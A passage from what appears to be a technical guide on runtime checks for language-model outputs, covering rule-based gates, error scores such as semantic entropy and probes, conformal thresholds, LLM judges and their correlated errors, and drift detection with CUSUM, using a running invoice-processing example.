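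Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 model on translating guidelines into AgentSpec rules. Its rules caught 87% of risky programs and prevented five of eight traffic violations, but some were too strict and others too lenient. It turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, which would stop a robot from watering plants. Its rules for protecting important system files sometimes covered only the files named in its examples.

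People make similar mistakes, as the baggage gate shows. Palumbo and colleagues recommend comparing the policy with the code to check that every requirement has a rule and every rule has a requirement that justifies it. Software can also search for contradictions, such as an action that one rule allows and another denies. A company can then run a new gate on past tool calls and inspect which ones it would have blocked. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks, so even a small sample would have exposed the problem.

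Some requirements can't be written as a fixed condition. For example, an airline may let staff waive a fee "in exceptional circumstances", but no database field records whether a case is exceptional. A developer can have a language model classify the customer's reason and then apply a rule to the result, but the check is then only as reliable as that classification.

The evidence behind these systems is still thin. Dantas and colleagues rated nine of the field's main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medical research. Seven received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. One of the seven is the claim that runtime rules achieve 100% compliance in closed settings, which rests on the AgentSpec and Agent-C studies. Another is the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, which rests only on the study by Sah and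 colleagues, and that study found no such reduction with the policy verifier.

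## Scores that estimate whether an output is wrong

When a language model summarises a complaint or decides whether a passenger's reason for a refund is exceptional, no fixed rule defines the right answer. Software can still compute a score that tends to be higher for wrong outputs than for correct ones, and flag every output above a threshold. The score can also help with invoices, where a wrong date may satisfy every rule. Because the score is an estimate, it will miss some errors and flag some correct outputs.

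Researchers usually rate a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and a random score has an AUROC of 0.5.

### Token probability

The simplest score uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36. Long answers have low products even when they are correct, so engineers usually take the geometric mean instead, which here is the square root of 0.36, or 0.6. A low mean suggests an error.

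A score based on the model's token probabilities needs almost no extra computation, but it measures how likely the model was to write a text, not whether the text is true. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this score on fields that GPT-4o had extracted from real invoices, 26% of them incorrectly, and found an AUROC of 0.705. Asking the model to state its own confidence did about as well, at 0.692. Many of the errors came from blurred print or garbled text, which a model can copy with high probability.

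Token probabilities also depend on wording. In the Feynman experiment described earlier, the model split the probability between two correct answers, "Queens, New York" and "New York City", so the probability of either one alone would understate the model's confidence about the birthplace.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy avoids the wording problem by comparing the meanings of several answers. Farquhar and colleagues brought the method to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version:

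1. The software asks the model the same question several times, with random sampling switched on.
2. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other.
3. The software calculates p, the share of the answers that fall into each group.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where Σ means adding up over all groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Canada four times and answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Grouped by city, Toronto has 1/2 of the answers and Montreal and Vancouver have 1/4 each, so the entropy is 1.5 with logarithms to base 2. It would be 2 if every answer named a different city and 0 if they all named the same one. The capital is Ottawa, so a model that answered "Toronto"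 all four times would get the lowest possible score despite being wrong.

Some versions weight each answer by its token probability instead of counting answers equally, as *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes. For invoice fields, the software can convert the values to a common form and count how many samples agree, so it doesn't need a second model to compare meanings. In Kumar's test, agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.744, which was only slightly better than token probability and took five times as much compute.

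*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Singaporean bank OCBC, reports AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.73 for the same method on invoices and advertising order forms. The study explains that many extraction errors are systematic, so the model returns the same wrong value in every sample.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes each token, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to predict errors from them. In its simplest form it computes

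p = σ(w·h + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but suppose there are three: h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = −1.5. Then w·h is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, adding b gives −1, and p is about 0.27.

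In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each item as supported or not. The trained probe scored every token as the model wrote it, with very little extra computation. On answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Adding small trainable components to the model raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90.

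The labels were imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. In a test with planted errors, Claude found 81% of the errors but also rejected 16% of the unchanged items.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same sets of answers. The table gives the AUROCs of three of them for Llama-3.1-8B. The probe is SAPLMA, an established design.

| Task | Token probability | Semantic entropy | Probe |
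|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Summarising | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Writing code | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Tool calls | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The tool-call result is encouraging for agents, but results vary with the model. On a smaller Llama model, token probability fell from 0.83 to 0.66 on the same task. Probes also need access to activations, which companies that sell online access to models usually don't provide.

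It is less clear how much a probe adds to signals that take less compute. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined activations with information from the output and gained only 0.002 to 0.06 in AUROC. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes in ordinary use. This may be because correctness is a relation between an output and the world, and a model need not represent that relation internally (*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, 2026).

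*Claim Laundering* (2026) tested whether software could tell that an agent's action on a phone had failed. Probes did much better than a classifier that used only the text describing the screen, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 compared with 0.59.

### Errors the model repeats

All these methods do worst on errors that the model makes confidently every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They measured how well each score separated these errors, and the less consistent ones, from correct answers. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions.

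| Score | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Semantic entropy performs much worse on self-consistent errors almost by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. The declines for token probability and probes are more informative, since neither score compares samples. The probes in the table were trained and tested on questions from the same collection. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe on one collection and tested it on the other, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was only 0.69 to 0.79.

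Larger models don't solve this problem. On science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

Strong but misleading associations are one source of confident errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, a city that often appears alongside his name in the training text. The model produces this answer in much the same way as it recalls a true fact. Detectors based on the internal state of a Llama model had AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. These errors made up only 16% of that model's mistakes overall, but nearly 30% of its mistakes about well-known subjects.

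In long answers, one false statement can also make the next harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive false statements. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on the later statements than on the first, probably because the model was continuing a story it had already begun. There were almost four times as many later statements as first ones.

The €2,910 total could be an error of this kind. If the model always takes the last large amount on the page, all five samples will return €2,910 with high token probabilities. Tan and colleagues found that different models rarely make the same errors, which is one reason to use a second model as a checker.

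### Distance from familiar inputs

A fourth score ignores the answer and measures how much the input differs from past data. Engineers call inputs from a different source or of a new kind "out of distribution". A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

d² = (x − μ) Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)ᵀ

Here x is the list of features of the new input, μ is their average in the past data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose there are two unrelated features, with averages of 10 and 100 and standard deviations of 1 and 20. For a new input at (13, 120), d² is (3/1)² + (20/20)² = 10. The first feature contributes 9 of the 10, even though it is only 3 away from its average, because it normally varies so little.

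A large distance doesn't mean the answer is wrong. If a supplier changes its invoice design, the input will look unusual even if the model reads it correctly. The check will also pass an invoice with a familiar design when the model takes the wrong amount from it.

The features may also fail to reveal that an input is new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats. Their evidence comes from images, but a language model's activations could have the same weakness.

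Distance is more useful when it measures something directly related to the error. Jin and colleagues compared the position of each extracted value with its usual position on past documents with a similar layout. This could catch the €2,910, which the supplier prints below the usual place for the total, even if the model made the same error every time. They combined position with image quality, rules and agreement with a second model, and reached an AUROC of 0.915 on real invoices.

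### Setting a threshold from known errors

A score needs a threshold, and conformal calibration is a way to choose one that limits the share of errors missed. It needs a sample of outputs that are known to be wrong. Suppose the invoice company has 99 of them:

1. The software scores all 99, with higher scores meaning "more likely to be wrong".
2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest.
3. It takes the 10th smallest as the threshold.
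4. From then on, it flags any output that scores at or above the threshold.

Suppose the model produces another wrong output. If it is like the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) sets out this step in its proof. The check misses the new error only if the new error's score is below the threshold. In that case at most nine of the old scores are lower, so the new score is in one of the first ten places. The probability of a miss is therefore at most 10%.

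This holds for any score and any model, but the 10% is an average over possible samples. For a particular set of 99 errors, the true miss rate will typically be within about three percentage points of 10%.

Calibration also doesn't make the score better at separating correct outputs from wrong ones. If the scores were random numbers, the procedure would still miss only about 10% of errors, but only because it would flag about 90% of all invoices, including about 8,900 correct ones a day.

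The same method can limit false alarms instead, if the sample consists of correct outputs. *ConformalGuard* (2026) does this for phishing detection, and *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) does it for semantic entropy.

Other versions limit the error rate among the outputs that the system accepts. Jin and colleagues set this limit at 10% and tested on real invoices. Using the model's stated confidence, the system could accept at most 1.6% of the fields. Using their combined score, it could accept 49%. A 10% limit would be far too loose for payments, but this was a hard test because the models had extracted nearly half of the fields wrongly.

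### Exchangeability and drift

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which in the example means that the 99 old scores and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) formally defines this as the condition that rearranging the data does not change its probability.

Drift breaks this assumption. Suppose a large supplier adopts a new template, and the model makes confident errors on it that receive low scores. If 40% of new errors score below the old threshold, the check will miss that share instead of 10%, with no signal that the guarantee has failed. Detecting such a change requires comparing many outputs.

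*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested a method calibrated to include the right answer among its candidates 90% of the time. The method met that target under the original conditions, but the rate fell to 73.9% when models faced unanimous wrong answers from others.

The sample can be unrepresentative from the start. If the 99 known errors are those suppliers complained about, they exclude errors that nobody noticed. A random audit avoids this bias, but at an error rate of 1%, a clerk would have to check about 9,900 invoices to find 99 errors.

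Several errors from the same document also provide less evidence than the same number from separate documents. *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) studied this in 800 receipts read by Claude Sonnet 5. Because errors clustered within receipts, the sample of fields gave only about as much information as half as many independent fields. With a standard threshold meant to limit errors among accepted fields to 10%, the error rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the random splits of the data.

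A more serious failure came from using the same fields to train the score and set the threshold. The error rate then averaged 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of splits. Using separate data for the two steps lowered the average to 9.6%, with 32% coverage. The strictest method, which treated each receipt as one unit, accepted only 6% of the fields.

### Rare errors and false alarms

When errors are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of 250 flagged invoices. Now suppose a check catches 90% of the day's 100 wrong invoices and flags 2% of the 9,900 correct ones:

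| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Correct | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms are real, or 31%, and ten errors pass. Bayes' theorem gives the same result in general form:

P(wrong | alarm) = P(wrong) × P(alarm | wrong) / P(alarm)

In this example, the share of alarms that are real is 0.01 × 0.9 / 0.0288, or about 31%. Catching every error would raise that share only to 34%, while halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 48%. If the model improved and made only ten errors a day, the same check would still raise about 200 false alarms a day, and just 4% of its alarms would be real.

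*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines how the rarity of break-ins to computer networks affects software that detects them. In its example, a site produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intruders. Even if the detector catches all 20, it can flag only about one in 100,000 harmless records if it is to keep two-thirds of its alarms real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems, because staff who receive mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore them.

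The invoice figures are optimistic. A score that catches 90% of errors while flagging only 2% of correct invoices would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.94, higher than most of the results above. Kumar measured an AUROC of 0.744 for agreement among five samples. If the scores of wrong and correct outputs formed two bell curves of equal width, a score with that AUROC would have to flag about 64% of correct invoices, or more than 6,000 a day, to catch 90% of errors.

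### The cost of each mistake

Whether to flag an output also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the output through has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The system should flag the output if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Rearranging gives a threshold for p:

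p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm costs €5 of a clerk's time and a miss costs the full invoice amount. For a €50 invoice, the threshold is 5/55, or 9.1%. For a €50,000 invoice, it is 5/50,005, or 0.01%.

The check in the previous example leaves two possible values of p. An invoice with an alarm has a 31% chance of being wrong, and one without an alarm has a chance of 10 in 9,712, or about 0.1%. If these chances are the same for large and small invoices, the best decisions are:

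| Invoice | Threshold | With an alarm (31%) | Without an alarm (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | 9.1% | Hold | Pay |
| €50,000 | 0.01% | Hold | Hold |

The company should therefore hold every €50,000 invoice, because even the 0.1% risk that remains after a clean result is ten times the threshold. Jin and colleagues describe the same imbalance in banking, where a wrongly approved value is a financial or compliance error but an unnecessary review only slightly reduces efficiency.

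The decisions are sensitive to the assumed costs. Many suppliers return overpayments, so a miss might cost only a tenth of the invoice. The thresholds would then be 50% and 0.1%. The company should then pay the €50 invoice despite the alarm, and the €50,000 invoice, which raised no alarm, would be a borderline case.

The formula also requires a true probability, but most raw scores are not probabilities. If a score is a true probability, about 5% of the outputs with a stated risk of 5% will be wrong. In Kumar's invoice test, the average gap between stated and actual accuracy was 20 percentage points for the combined score. Adjusting the score on separate labelled data reduced the gap to about three points. That may be enough for the €50 invoice, but not for a threshold of 0.01%, at which a clerk who checked 10,000 outputs would expect to find one error.

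## Using a second model as the checker

Suppose a customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and that she wants her money back, not a replacement. A language model files the letter as a request for a replacement. The record fits the schema, "replacement" is a permitted value, and the word appears in the letter, so the checks on format and source pass. A second language model can compare the record with the letter and report the mismatch.

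No fixed rule can compare meanings in this way, which is the main reason to use a model as a checker. The main drawback is that the second model may make the same mistake as the first.

### Four designs

A judge applies written criteria to another model's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that judges cost less and work faster than human graders. The table compares a judge with three other designs.

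| Design | What it receives | What it returns | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The input, the output and written criteria | A score or verdict, often with a reason | One extra model call | One call, longer if the judge reasons first |
| Trained classifier | The output, or the model's activations | The probability of a particular fault | Labelled examples in advance, then little per output | Usually a fraction of a second |
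| Vote among models | The original input, sent to each model | The most common answer and the level of agreement | One call per model | That of the slowest model, if all run at once |
| Same model again ("self-consistency") | The original input, sent several times | The most common answer and the level of agreement | One call per repeat | About one call, if all run at once |

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 models, from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. At those prices, checking 10,000 invoices a day with a judge that reads 2,000 tokens per invoice would cost between $3 and $100 a day, plus the cost of any reasoning the judge writes. The delay may matter more, since adding a judge made faulty runs in the SilentGuard experiments take about five times as long.

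A classifier is fast but tends to recognise only faults that resemble its training examples. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained one to find false statements that two models had both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of data and 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A judge needs no such training, since an engineer can add a criterion by writing a sentence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares judges with specialised "decision models", which its subtitle describes as cheaper, faster and wrong in the same places.

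### N-version programming

Software engineers studied shared mistakes long before language models existed. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

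*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

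Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs from the two universities shared faults, so having the same teacher can't explain the result. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer tested for only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

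In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

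Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very poor program accounts for more than half of that 387, and two good programs can always outvote it. If two of the three programs contain the circle mistake, the majority is wrong.

Voting among programs helps least when one model writes all of them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from 12 models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When a single model wrote all the programs, that share was below 30%.

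### What a second checker adds

The benefit of a second checker depends on how much its misses overlap with those of the first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong outputs that the two checkers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent. Gorbett and colleagues give the formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each checker misses 10% of wrong outputs. The first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is the rate at which both miss the same wrong output if their misses are independent. Each square root is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.5 percentage points, and raises that rate to 5.5%.

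When the first checker misses an error, the second misses it too 55% of the time. Of the 100 wrong invoices a day, five or six would therefore pass both checkers, rather than the one expected if their misses were independent. The pair is still better than one checker, which would miss ten. But if the harness holds every invoice that either checker flags, the company has to handle false alarms from both.

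Together, two checkers miss no more errors than the better one misses alone. A single checker that misses 2% beats this pair, so a more accurate checker can catch more errors than a more diverse set.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used probes to read 15 open-weight models' judgments of whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly.

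They also examined the models' ordinary yes-or-no answers. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the statements that a typical pair accepted were false. Half of all statements in this test were false, so the share would be much lower in a system with a 1% error rate.

When two checkers make the same error, they agree, so comparing their answers won't reveal it. A logical test can catch some of these errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Without any labelled answers, this showed that at least 2% to 11% of the statements the models jointly accepted in the datasets tested were false. The test can't detect a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one.

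### Panels of models

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a measured correlation of 0.391 are worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

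Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, but people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. However, the panel was also worth only about two votes on a benchmark with fixed answers. A panel still has a practical advantage for a company without labelled examples, which can't tell which single model is best.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

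A vote also can't produce a correct answer that no model gives. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, so no way of choosing among their answers could have got more than about 95% right. Better models may not remove these shared failures, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more strongly correlated.

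These results seem to conflict with the finding of Tan and colleagues, described earlier, that different models rarely make the same errors. The number of possible answers probably explains part of the difference. If two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must give the same answer, but if they both misread an invoice total, they may return different amounts, and the harness can hold the invoice because they disagree. Agreement on an amount is therefore stronger evidence than agreement on a verdict, unless the page contains another amount easily mistaken for the total, such as the account balance.

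### Agreement with experts

Raw agreement with experts can make a judge look better than it is. A judge that approved all 10,000 invoices would agree with an expert on 99% of them and catch no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. For the judge that approves everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 99%, so κ is 0.

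Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on 350 items, each with two answers and a label based on objective correctness. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and the best judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the label 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a separate test of human preferences but 20th on this one, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of how a judge will do on another. The researchers turned off reasoning in several models, which may have lowered those models' scores.

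Judges can agree very closely with experts when the criteria are narrow. In *SecRespond* (2026), a test of agents that respond to cyberattacks, judges graded specific checkpoints, and their agreement with a security expert was 0.94 (weighted kappa). In *AppellateGen* (2026), a judge rated AI-written appeal rulings on broader qualities such as legal reasoning, and its agreement with four legal experts ranged from about 0.45 to 0.77, depending on the criterion. The two studies differ in other ways too, so narrow criteria may not explain the whole gap.

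### Bias and instability

Some judges prefer an answer because of its position. When Norman and colleagues showed pairs of answers in both orders, Qwen 3 8B chose the same position about 69% of the time instead of 50%. It was also one of the most consistent judges, with a repeatability score of 0.992 out of 1. Repeating the same comparison would therefore not have exposed the bias. A runtime check can avoid position bias by giving the judge one output at a time.

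Length had almost no effect on the verdicts in that study, but the study used only one set of instructions. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which long medical answers still scored highly after researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

Ansari and colleagues also tested whether judges favour their own answers. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The judges were ranking the same answers, so answer quality can't explain the difference.

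The cause of self-preference is less clear. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a model may prefer its own wrong answer because it judges badly on questions it can't solve, whoever wrote the answer. After they controlled for this, only 51% of earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant. Either way, a model that misunderstands a document is likely to approve its own misreading during a runtime check.

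Judges can also change their verdicts from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small, older OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair, and recovering the majority reliably took 11 repeats. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

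This test was deliberately difficult and used random sampling. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a newer judge model labelled 200 responses twice at temperature 0 and gave 96.5% of them the same label both times.

### What improves a judge

A judge needs evidence that can distinguish a right answer from a wrong one, such as the extra counts in the SilentGuard experiments.

A narrow question also helps. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found comparatively little bias on criteria that are easier to verify. In the invoice system, the harness could ask "Which printed label belongs to €2,910?" instead of "Is this record correct?", which invites a general impression. Ordinary code would then compare the judge's reply with the labels that suppliers use for a total, and hold the payment if the reply is "account balance". Asked the same question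 about 24 February, the judge should reply "delivery date", which would expose the wrong invoice date that passed all the checks on individual fields.

Letting judges reason before their verdicts may help a single judge but make the judges on a panel more likely to make the same mistakes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that longer reasoning made judges less likely to favour their own incorrect answers. In Kohli's experiment, however, step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

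A checker with a different source of information can avoid some shared errors. If scanning software misreads €950 as €590 and both models read the scanned text, they will probably agree on €590. A second model that reads the original image may read €950. It should extract the amount before it sees the first model's answer, so that the answer can't influence it.

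## Detecting a fall in quality across many outputs

Suppose the invoice model's error rate rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. The company now processes 150 invoices a day incorrectly instead of 100, and the extra 50 errors look like the ones the model made before. Engineers can't detect the change from any single invoice, because the model also made mistakes at the old rate. They have to estimate the error rate from many outputs and check whether it has changed.

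Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or error rate. It can happen when a supplier redesigns its invoices, a provider replaces the model behind an online service, or a colleague edits the prompt.

### How many labelled outputs it takes

The most direct method is to have a clerk check a random sample and count the errors. Let p₀ be the normal error rate and p₁ the higher rate that the company wants to detect. The number of outputs the clerk has to label as right or wrong is approximately

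n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. For a rise in the error rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, the sample size n is about 2,800. That sample contains about 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new one, and the company raises an alarm if the clerk finds more than 37.

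Detecting a small rise in the error rate can take about 2,800 labelled invoices, or four weeks at 100 invoices a day. If each check costs €5 of the clerk's time, the total is about €14,000. Larger rises need far less data, and a jump from 1% to 5% takes only about 110 labelled invoices.

The formula assumes the company already knows the normal rate. If it has to estimate both rates, it needs about 6,100 labelled outputs for each.

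### CUSUM

A company that waits four weeks for a result will be slow to notice a sudden jump. If it runs a 5% test every day instead, it will get a false alarm about every 20 days. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a rule called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which carries evidence over from one day to the next:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

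Here x_t is the number of errors on day t, and the sum S starts at 0. The allowance k is usually halfway between the normal number of errors and the number the company wants to detect. On a normal day x_t is usually below k, so S falls back towards zero. After a lasting rise in errors, the small excesses over k add up.

Suppose a clerk checks 200 invoices a day and normally finds two errors. The company wants to detect a doubling to four, so it sets k = 3 and h = 4. The true error rate doubles at the start of day 6.

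| Day | Errors (x) | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | +1 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | +2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 9 | 5 | +2 | 5 (alarm) |

No single day in this series is unusual, since at the normal rate five or more errors occur by chance about once in 19 days. If errors are independent, these settings give a false alarm about once in 200 days and detect a doubling of the error rate after about five days on average. A rule applied to each day separately would need a limit of seven errors to give as few false alarms, and it would take about nine days to detect the doubling.

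*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) notes that, as the allowed rate of false alarms becomes very low, CUSUM's delay approaches the shortest any detector can achieve at that rate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an operator can reduce a complicated system to one score per time step and monitor that score, so labelled errors aren't required. The score could be the daily average of a judge's ratings, but an alarm would then show only that the ratings had changed.

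### Fixed test questions on the live system

An operator can avoid most of the labelling by sending questions with known answers to the live system. The invoice company could keep 200 old invoices with verified records and run them through the same servers, prompt and harness as the day's new invoices.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a public version of this method. An outside group, Marginlab, gives the coding agent Claude Code the same 50 programming tasks every day and combines the results by week and month. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can move the daily result by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Detecting a three-percentage-point drop would take about 1,700 task results.

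Some tests detect only whether a model has changed, which takes much less computation than measuring its quality. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a one-token request every hour to 189 online model services and compared the probabilities each returned for the next token. In more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the model to stay the same.

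Many services don't reveal token probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely, because even a tiny change in the model can alter how often each appears. The method has to compare frequencies over repeated requests, since the outputs also vary when the model hasn't changed. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only the output text.

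A changed model may be better or worse, so an alarm from such a test is a reason to run a proper evaluation. A test with fixed questions also can't detect a change in what customers send. If a supplier adopts a new template, the system will still process the 200 old invoices correctly, even if it gets the new ones wrong.

### Release to a small share of traffic

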